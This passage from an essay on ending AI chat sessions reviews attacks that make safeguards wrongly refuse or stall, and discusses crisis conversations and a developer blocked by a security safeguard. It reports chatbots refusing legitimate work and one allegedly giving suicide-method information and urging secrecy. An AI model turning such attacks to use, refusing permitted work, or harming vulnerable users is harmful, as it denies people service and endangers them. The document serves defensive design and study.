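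This can happen without anyone intending it. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes how harmful text in the documents a model looks up can make it refuse a harmless question. A nurse who asks about safe doses could be refused if the search also turns up a page about poisoning.

### Blocking people through their own prompts

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first released in 2024) examines how an attacker could make a safeguard reject harmless requests. It covers four situations. In two of them, the attacker adds text to the prompt template, the fixed wording that a user's software wraps around each message. In one of these the attacker knows the safeguard's internal parameters, and in the other the attacker can only query it. In the remaining two situations, the attacker tampers with the data used to fine-tune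 the model, with or without a trigger phrase that activates the blocking later.

The table shows the share of harmless requests that each model rejected when the added text came at the end of the request:

| Model | Altered template, parameters known | Altered template, queries only | Poisoned training data | Poisoned training data and trigger phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% | – | – |
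| GPT-3.5 | – | 52.7% | 57.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | – | 15.5% | 2.3% | 12.5% |

The attack on Llama Guard 3 was less reliable when the trigger phrase appeared at a random place in the request instead of at the start, but it still blocked 83.5% of requests if the attacker knew the parameters. Text designed for Llama Guard 3 also blocked 65.8% of requests on Llama Guard 2, but only 0.7% on GPT-4o.

The researchers tried two existing defences against the template attack, one that makes random changes to the input and one that adds protective text. With either defence, the safeguards blocked fewer harmless requests under attack but performed much worse in ordinary use, catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly flagging more than 10% of harmless ones.

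All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The attacks also require considerable access. Somebody who can change the templates on a user's computer can often do worse than block a chatbot, although blocking may be harder to notice. The more realistic danger is probably a template downloaded from a stranger. Zhang, Xiong and Mao advise users who see many failed requests to inspect their templates and settings by hand.

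Images can have the same effect. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and Yin (2026) changed harmless images in ways people can't see, causing four safety models to reject legitimate requests containing them. The attack succeeded 84% of the time. This figure measures how easily an attacker can turn an accepted image into a rejected one, which is the relevant question when users share images with one another. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that the figure doesn't measure how often the models block harmless images in normal use, because Shi and colleagues used only images that the models had accepted before the changes.

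### Blocking people through retrieved documents

Despite GPT-4o's low rates, later work on a different attack gives little reason to think that better models will solve the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents related to a question and gives them to the model with the question. The attacker only has to add a document to a collection that accepts outside contributions, such as a wiki or a forum, and never touches the user's software.

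The researchers took 200 harmless questions from each of three standard sets and added one document per question. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models left between 46% and 94.5% of the questions unanswered, depending on the model and the question set. These figures exclude questions that the model couldn't answer before the attack. But they count any reply without a real answer, so some of the failures may be admissions of ignorance rather than safety refusals.

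GPT-5.2, one of the most capable models in the test, was among the easiest to block. The researchers tried six defences with it:

| Set of questions | Blocked with no defence | Blocked with the best defence | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76.3% | 53.7% | A fake-news detector |
| MS MARCO | 68.5% | 43.8% | Rewording the question |
| HotpotQA | 94.5% | 76.9% | A fake-news detector |

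No defence worked well on all three datasets. The fake-news detector hardly helped on MS MARCO, and rewording the question slightly increased blocking on HotpotQA. Filtering the retrieved documents could make things worse by removing honest documents and keeping the planted one. Checking each refusal a second time made almost no difference, because the planted document still justified the refusal.

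Li and colleagues ran these experiments in test systems, so the results don't show how often anyone does this in practice. The experiments measured lost answers rather than ended sessions, which would do more damage. Suppose a company's assistant has 10,000 sessions a day, 2% of them involve a question about expenses, and someone plants a document that triggers an alarm whenever the question comes up. If the assistant refuses to answer, employees lose 200 answers a day but can continue with other work. If it ends the session, they lose 200 sessions. If three ended sessions also lead to a lockout, the document will lock out everyone who asks about expenses three times, much as the bidders locked out their rivals.

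### Stalling the guardrail

An attacker can also deny service by preventing a safeguard from reaching a verdict. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agent guardrails that are themselves language models. The guardrail reads the agent's task, its history and whatever it has found, then allows or blocks each action. The agent has to wait for the verdict, so anything that lengthens the guardrail's reasoning also delays the agent.

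Text planted in the material that an agent reads made guardrails produce 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual in tests of the guardrail alone. In one test on a shopping website, the average delay per step rose from 1.3 to 35 seconds. The researchers then gave the guardrail a time limit of 30 seconds and compared two rules for what happens when it runs out:

| Condition | Shopping tasks completed, out of 10 | Times the guardrail timed out |
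|---|---|---|
| Clean website | 5 | 0 |
| Planted text, no 30-second limit | 4 | 5 |
| Planted text, allow the action after 30 seconds | 6 | 17 |
| Planted text, block the action after 30 seconds | 3 | 34 |

The guardrail in the third row fails open. In one task, the agent entered payment details and completed a purchase even though the guardrail had timed out on 10 of the 11 steps. The guardrail in the last row fails closed, and it blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. In both cases the safeguard itself failed, unlike at turn eight of the ransomware example.

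With only ten tasks, a difference of one or two completed tasks could be due to chance. The number of timeouts is stronger evidence that the attacker gains something under either rule.

The delay can also affect people who never read the planted text. When several agents shared one guardrail, a single poisoned agent occupied it for more than 12 minutes. The other agents waited about two minutes, and overall output fell by 23.3%. In a test with a coding agent, text in a project's introductory file raised the total time spent on safety checks for a typical task from about 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes. The file stays in the project, so it can slow down every developer whose agent reads it. Planted text also caused false warnings of high risk, which would have blocked legitimate work.

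Zhou and colleagues found no good defence. A standard filter for malicious instructions gave the planted text a score of almost zero, and with a cap on the guardrail's output, the system still had to either fail open or fail closed. They also report that guardrails with stronger reasoning produced longer analyses, but the evidence for this is mixed. On the shopping site, the planted text slowed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 about sevenfold and GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model, about 28-fold.

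A provider could interrupt unusually long reasoning. *OTora* (2026), which studies similar attacks on agents, warns that a strict threshold would also interrupt difficult but legitimate tasks, while a loose one would let slower attacks continue.

### Keeping other people's text from counting against the user

These results suggest a rule for any system that ends sessions. Text that the user did not write should not be able to end the session or count against the user's account. The system should first drop that text or quarantine it, meaning that it sets the text aside where the model can't read it. To do this, it has to record where each piece of text came from. When an alarm goes off, it could then take these steps:

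1. Withhold the reply.
2. Score the conversation again without the text from web pages, files and other outside sources. Also leave out any of the model's replies that repeat or summarise that text.
3. If the score is still dangerous, treat the alarm as a response to the user's own messages and apply the normal rule.
4. If the score is now harmless, quarantine the outside text, tell the user which item caused the problem, and continue the session without recording a violation.

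The second score adds little computation, because the system needs it only after an alarm. To find out which of five retrieved documents caused the alarm, the system could remove them one at a time. If alarms occur on 1% of requests, this adds an average of 0.05 extra checks per request. The same approach could work when the model itself refuses, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, but the system would then have to generate new answers, which takes more computation. None of the six defences they tried removed documents one at a time to see whether the refusal disappeared, so we don't yet know how well this would work. It could fail if an attacker plants several documents on the same topic.

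An attacker can't get the ransomware script by putting the request in a file, because quarantine hides the file from the model as well as from the check for danger. At turn eight, the attacker could upload a document that asks for the script and type only "please do what the file says", but the model couldn't read the document to follow its instructions. There would be a serious loophole if the system ignored the file when checking for danger but still showed it to the model.

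The attacker keeps the session and can try another file, just as after a refusal. A provider can limit this by holding the user responsible for uploading the same text again after the system has explained why it quarantined the file. The provider could then count a further alarm in the normal way. This resembles Anthropic's last-resort rule for Claude.

Quarantine also hinders honest users. Someone who investigates cyberattacks may need the model to read a malicious file, and removing the file makes the session useless for that task. The system could offer to switch this user to a weaker model that is allowed to read the file. The user would also know which file caused the problem.

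The stopping rule does not protect users against altered templates. The user's software combines the template with the user's message and sends them to the provider as one piece of text. The provider could tell them apart only if the software labeled each part, and an attacker who controls the software could change the labels.

When a guardrail stalls, the provider can at least limit the damage by blocking only the action the guardrail failed to check, without ending the session or recording a violation, and then quarantining the page the agent was reading. If each session has its own share of the guardrail's time, one poisoned page can't delay other sessions. The agent may still fail to complete a purchase on that page, but it can try another shop.

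Finally, a provider can count alarms by source as well as by account. If the same web page sets off alarms in 50 unrelated accounts, the page is a more likely cause than the 50 users, and the provider can quarantine it for everyone. This has the same weakness as blocking internet addresses, because an attacker can spread the text over many pages. Someone might also get a competitor's whole website quarantined by posting a comment there that sets off alarms, so the provider should remove only as much text as it takes to stop the alarm.

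## When does ending a session leave the user worse off?

A stopping rule can hurt users even when nobody is trying to abuse it. Ending a session may take away the only listener a person in crisis was willing to talk to, leave a company's database migration half finished, or keep a developer from repairing a security flaw. Each of these stops may prevent some harm, but it also shifts some to the user, who has to cope without the model, and the shifted harm shouldn't count as prevented.

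### The case for ending a crisis conversation

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They say OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never stopped a conversation. They ask the court to order "automatic conversation-termination when self-harm or suicide methods are discussed".

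The best argument for such a rule is that safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer it should have withheld. The Raines cite OpenAI's own test results for GPT-4o, the model their son used. It scored 100% on self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt and 73.5% when each was a conversation of several turns. The conversations may have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole difference.

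The Raines also object to the written rules OpenAI adopted for ChatGPT in May 2024. The earlier rules required it to refuse requests for self-harm content. The new ones required it to make users feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". The Raines argue that the new rules kept their son talking when the safest response was to stop and direct him to real help.

But the complaint tends to equate refusing with ending. The old rule required the model to reply with something like "I can't answer that", which leaves the session open. The Raines' other examples of OpenAI stopping conversations, over copyrighted books and images of public figures, are also refusals, and one includes an invitation to ask for something else. This evidence supports a firm refusal at least as well as ending the session.

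A rule that closes single sessions is also poorly suited to this kind of danger. The Raines describe thousands of chats and almost four hours of use a day by March 2025. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, argues that risk develops over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. Such a heavy user would probably open another chat, and the new one might have no record of the danger.

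OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. If that count is right, it also shows the limits of repeating a referral without changing how the conversation continues.

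### The case for staying

Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation with someone who may be at imminent risk, and some evidence supports this caution. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews about how people experience refusals when they seek mental health support from a chatbot. One clinician said that merely giving a crisis number could make people feel "the AI is hanging up on them", and closing the session would presumably feel worse. The clinicians still generally favoured referring people to human care, because they thought a chatbot's unpredictable replies were the greater risk.

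Some people won't follow a referral to human services. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), which studied people who had turned to AI in a crisis, found that they were willing to accept help but overwhelmingly wary of the human services available. One participant avoided 988, the US suicide and crisis line, after it had checked their location, and one complained that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". A substantial number did take a constructive step, such as contacting a professional or a peer. But a study like this can only include survivors, so it can't establish how often such conversations end badly.

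In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research for Crisis Text Line, a text-message support service. In one study of adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none reported calling a crisis line after the chatbot suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing. The reviewers call a referral the bare minimum, since it leaves the next step to the person in crisis. They also found no research that followed young people over time to see how chatbots affected their risk of suicide, so nobody can say with confidence whether ending these conversations would save more lives than continuing them.

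Detecting risk is also difficult. Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots handle explicit statements about suicide best and often miss hints spread over several messages. Some chatbots have refused to answer "What is suicide?", which a student or a bereaved parent might ask. If explicit statements ended sessions, the people who speak most plainly would be cut off, while sessions would continue for those who only hint. Users could also learn to hide what a counsellor would most need to know.

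### Stopping the content and keeping the channel

A provider can withhold dangerous content without closing the conversation, and recent laws mostly take this approach. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) sets out the rules in three US states. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) covers New York, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) covers China.

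| Place | In force from | Main duties when a user may be suicidal |
|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Detect the risk and refer the user to crisis services |
| California | January 2026 | Prevent harmful content and refer the user to crisis services |
| China | July 2026 | Calm the user and encourage them to seek help; if life is in danger, intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
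| Washington | January 2027 | Detect the risk, refer the user, and take reasonable steps to prevent content that encourages or describes self-harm |
| Oregon | January 2027 | Prevent content that encourages self-harm, refer the user to 988 or a youth line, and provide "additional intervention" if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts |

These laws target companion chatbots, which build a continuing relationship with the user, though Gluck notes that California's and Washington's definitions may also cover general assistants.

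As introduced, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) set a stricter rule that would have required operators to "immediately interrupt a conversation" in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts. The bill didn't define "interrupt", which could have meant anything from a pause to a permanent ending. The version the legislature passed in March has no such duty and instead requires operators to use clinical best practice to decide what to do when a user continues after a referral.

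*SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* (Nieubuurt, 2026) records that a House committee changed the required protocol and discussed the opportunity to intervene in a crisis, but it gives no reason for the change. In Willamette Week's *New Guardrails for AI Companions Could Be Coming to Oregon* (2026), Dwight Holton, who runs an Oregon crisis line and helped bring the issue to the bill's sponsor, praised the bill for trying to turn a moment of crisis "into a moment of intervention, of hope".

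China's draft rules required a person to take over the conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026). The scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final rules partly avoid this problem by requiring contact with someone the user or family has already named.

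In practice, the middle course could work like this:

1. The system withholds any reply that describes methods or encourages self-harm, and continues to do so however the user rewords the request.
2. The model tells the user that it won't discuss methods but will keep talking about how they are and who could be with them.
3. The app offers a direct connection to a human service, explains what that service will learn about the user, and keeps the chat open while they wait.
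4. If the danger continues, the provider alerts a person whom the user chose in advance.

A system has to remember that a user said they were at high risk, even after the user changes the subject. Zuromski and colleagues describe an experiment in which the user first said they were at high risk and then presented the question as hypothetical or academic. Most of the models gave enough information to answer the original question in fewer than two turns. Closing long sessions wouldn't solve this problem, because the exchanges were so short.

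OpenAI has built several of these parts. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that OpenAI would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. This is the reverse of Anthropic's fallback, because the conversation moves to a model that should handle it better. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative for OpenAI to notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern.

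OpenAI also developed safety summaries, short notes that carry evidence of risk forward. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The figure measures reply quality, so we can't infer from it how many people were better off.

The same technique might help when safeguards weaken over a long conversation. The provider could give the model a fresh context containing only a safety summary and the latest messages, while the user still sees one conversation. This would remove much of the text that weakens the safeguards without ending the session. But the model would also lose access to things the user had confided, which could itself feel like rejection.

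Handing the user over to a person is difficult too. Holton told Oregon lawmakers that volunteers on the youth line have to convince people every day that they aren't talking to an AI. A user who reaches a volunteer through a chatbot's window may be even harder to convince, so the app should make it obvious that a person has taken over.

Ending a session prevents further harmful replies in it, but so does a reliable block on the content. Ending the session therefore adds the most protection when the block often fails, as it may in long conversations, judging by GPT-4o's 73.5%. But it also leaves the user without a listener, possibly in the middle of the night. A provider with a reliable block has little reason to impose that loss. If the block is unreliable, the choice is harder, and the provider should at least connect the user to a person before ending the session.

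### An agent halfway through a database migration

A company asks an agent to move ten million customer records to a new database. The agent copies them in 1,000 batches, each taking six seconds, so the whole copy should take 100 minutes. After 612 batches, it asks to read a table of encrypted passwords. The migration requires this, but it also looks like data theft, and the provider ends the session. (The numbers are invented.)

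The damage depends on how far the migration has got:

| Stage at which the session ends | Condition of the data | Safest next step |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, with customers still using the old database | The old database is complete | Resume the copy later or discard it |
| Some parts of the website use the new database and others the old | New orders are split between the two | Move all parts back to one database and reconcile the orders |
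| The whole website uses the new database | The newest orders exist only there | Complete the move, because going back would lose orders |
| The agent has deleted the old database | Only a backup could restore it | Check the new database and repair any gaps |

In the first stage, a stop does little harm if the agent has prepared for it. The agent can copy each batch as a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all, and save a checkpoint that records the last batch it completed. A stop then undoes at most six seconds of copying. If the agent had put the whole copy into one transaction, a stop would undo about 61 minutes of work. Without transactions, part of a batch might be missing and nobody would know which part.

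In the second stage, even a pause can do damage. If the website takes 40 orders a minute and nobody notices the stop for eight hours, the company has 19,200 orders to reconcile. Rolling back to an earlier consistent state is the obvious remedy in the first stage but dangerous in the third. If customers have used the new database for 15 minutes, going back to the old one would lose 600 orders unless someone copied them across first.

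Closing the conversation may also leave other software running. If the agent started a script to copy the records, that script can continue unsupervised after the model has stopped. Stolte and colleagues made the same point about steering motors, that stopping a component doesn't guarantee a safe system.

Industrial plants deal with such problems through a controlled shutdown. For an agent, the equivalent would be a bounded wind-down, a short list of permitted actions with a deadline:

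1. Block the password table and refuse all new work.
2. Let the current batch finish, or have the database undo it.
3. Stop any scripts that the agent started.
4. Put the website into the condition that the company chose in advance for this stage.
5. Record the last checkpoint, the database in use and the remaining steps, and alert the person responsible.
6. Withdraw the agent's access after two minutes, even if a step has failed.

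Ordinary software should carry out this list, using steps the company has tested. If an attacker controls the agent, letting it "finish safely" could give the attacker two more minutes to steal data. The deadline also has to suit the task, because two minutes may be too short to move a large website back to one database.

The ransomware example shows why "finish the current task" is a poor general rule. Suppose an agent has paused the backups and encrypted half the shared drive when the alarm goes off. Finishing would encrypt the other half. Stopping at once could leave the backups off and lose the encryption key, if the key existed only in the agent's running program. The wind-down should stop the encryption, save the key where the drive's owner can reach it, and restart the backups. These steps help the administrator and thwart an attacker.

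In Claude Code, a blocked step usually leads to a fallback or a pause rather than ending the session. Developers who build their own agents on the API have to decide what happens to a half-finished job after a refusal. They would need to write the steps for winding it down, since a provider can't know which of a customer's databases to treat as authoritative.

Refusing access to the password table would prevent the suspected theft as long as the refusal held. Ending the session adds protection if the whole agent is compromised and might look for another way in. But it also harms the company and customers whose orders go missing. A wind-down lets the provider stop a suspicious agent with much less harm to both.

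### A developer who can't fix their own product

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes how a senior product engineer asked Claude Code in November 2026 to look for easy security improvements in a project they were working on. Claude found an oversight that needed only a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped it while it was working. The engineer had run into such blocks before, when checking whether published attacks would work against their own services. On those occasions, Claude had offered an older model, which still tended to resist.

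Anthropic lets security professionals apply for an exemption, but the engineer objected to the terms. Applicants have to show an identity document and lose any special arrangement that limits how long Anthropic keeps their data. They may wait several business days and may be turned down. The engineer instead used open-weight models hosted in the EU, such as GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw, helped to fix it and checked the repair.

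The engineer argues that the safeguard hinders defenders but not attackers, because criminals don't apply for exemptions when they can use models without safeguards, including open-weight models altered to remove refusals. The argument is strong in this case, because if GLM 5.3 can find and repair the flaw, an attacker could probably use it to find the same flaw. The block then prevented almost no harm, and it would have left the product's users exposed if the engineer had given up.

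The argument is weaker when the guarded model can do something that freely available models can't. Such a model may supply expertise that the attacker lacks. The engineer compares AI to a kitchen knife, which anyone can buy without showing a passport, but a knife gives every buyer much the same ability. A safeguard on the strongest model can still prevent attacks that need the model's extra ability, even if it doesn't stop simple ones.

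When we count the harm prevented, we can leave out attackers who get equivalent help elsewhere. Suppose a provider blocks 1,000 security requests, ten of them from attackers, and six of those attackers get equivalent help from another model. The provider has prevented at most four attacks. If each of the 990 honest users loses an hour, they lose about 248 hours per attack prevented, compared with 99 hours if no attacker had an alternative.

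There is little evidence that honest users are leaving. The engineer's post shows only that one person used another model for this job. The founder who told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions, gave no figures. To measure this, a provider could compare how many users cut back after a wrong block with how many similar users cut back without one.

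Where they went would also matter. The engineer chose a model that complied with the request, but that model may still have had safeguards. Either way, Anthropic can no longer observe the work, correct its classifier or notice if an account starts to behave like an attacker's. If the provider had ended the session instead of blocking the fix, the engineer could also have lost the context in which Claude found the flaw.

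### What notice, export, reasons and appeals can repair

Each remedy helps some of these users more than others:

| Remedy | Person in crisis | Company with an interrupted agent | Blocked developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the stop | Helps if it comes with a connection to a person; a bare warning may feel like rejection | Allows time for a wind-down | Allows time to save the work |
| Export | A copy of the conversation to show a counsellor | The checkpoint and a list of completed changes | The diagnosis and any code already written |
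| Reason | A plain statement of what the model won't discuss | The action that set off the alarm | The category of the block, so that the developer doesn't blame the code |
| Appeal | Usually too slow | Useful if someone answers within minutes | Useful if it succeeds before an attacker finds the flaw |

Giving notice before ending a session is risky if the user is an attacker, who could use the time to copy replies or try one last request. The provider can avoid most of this risk by first blocking new requests and leaving only the export open. It should also exclude any withheld replies from the export.

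When Claude ends a chat, Anthropic invites the user to give feedback. This can help Anthropic correct mistakes, but it is an appeal only if someone has to decide the case and reply. China's rules for companion services are stricter. According to Latham & Watkins, providers must let users copy their chat history and must set up an appeals process with stated timelines. They must also give notice before closing a whole service, though not specifically before ending one conversation. The rules exclude work assistants, so they wouldn't help the company or the developer, who have the most work to export.

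An exemption is a kind of appeal in advance. The engineer who complained was sure they could prove that they controlled the product, and a provider could check this automatically. It could give the user a random code to place on the live website, much as certificate authorities do to check who controls a web address. This would take minutes instead of days and might not require a passport. The exemption should cover only that website, because controlling one product is not evidence that a user has good intentions towards anyone else's. An attacker who had already taken over the site could also pass this check, so the provider would still need to watch for requests that make sense only for an intruder.
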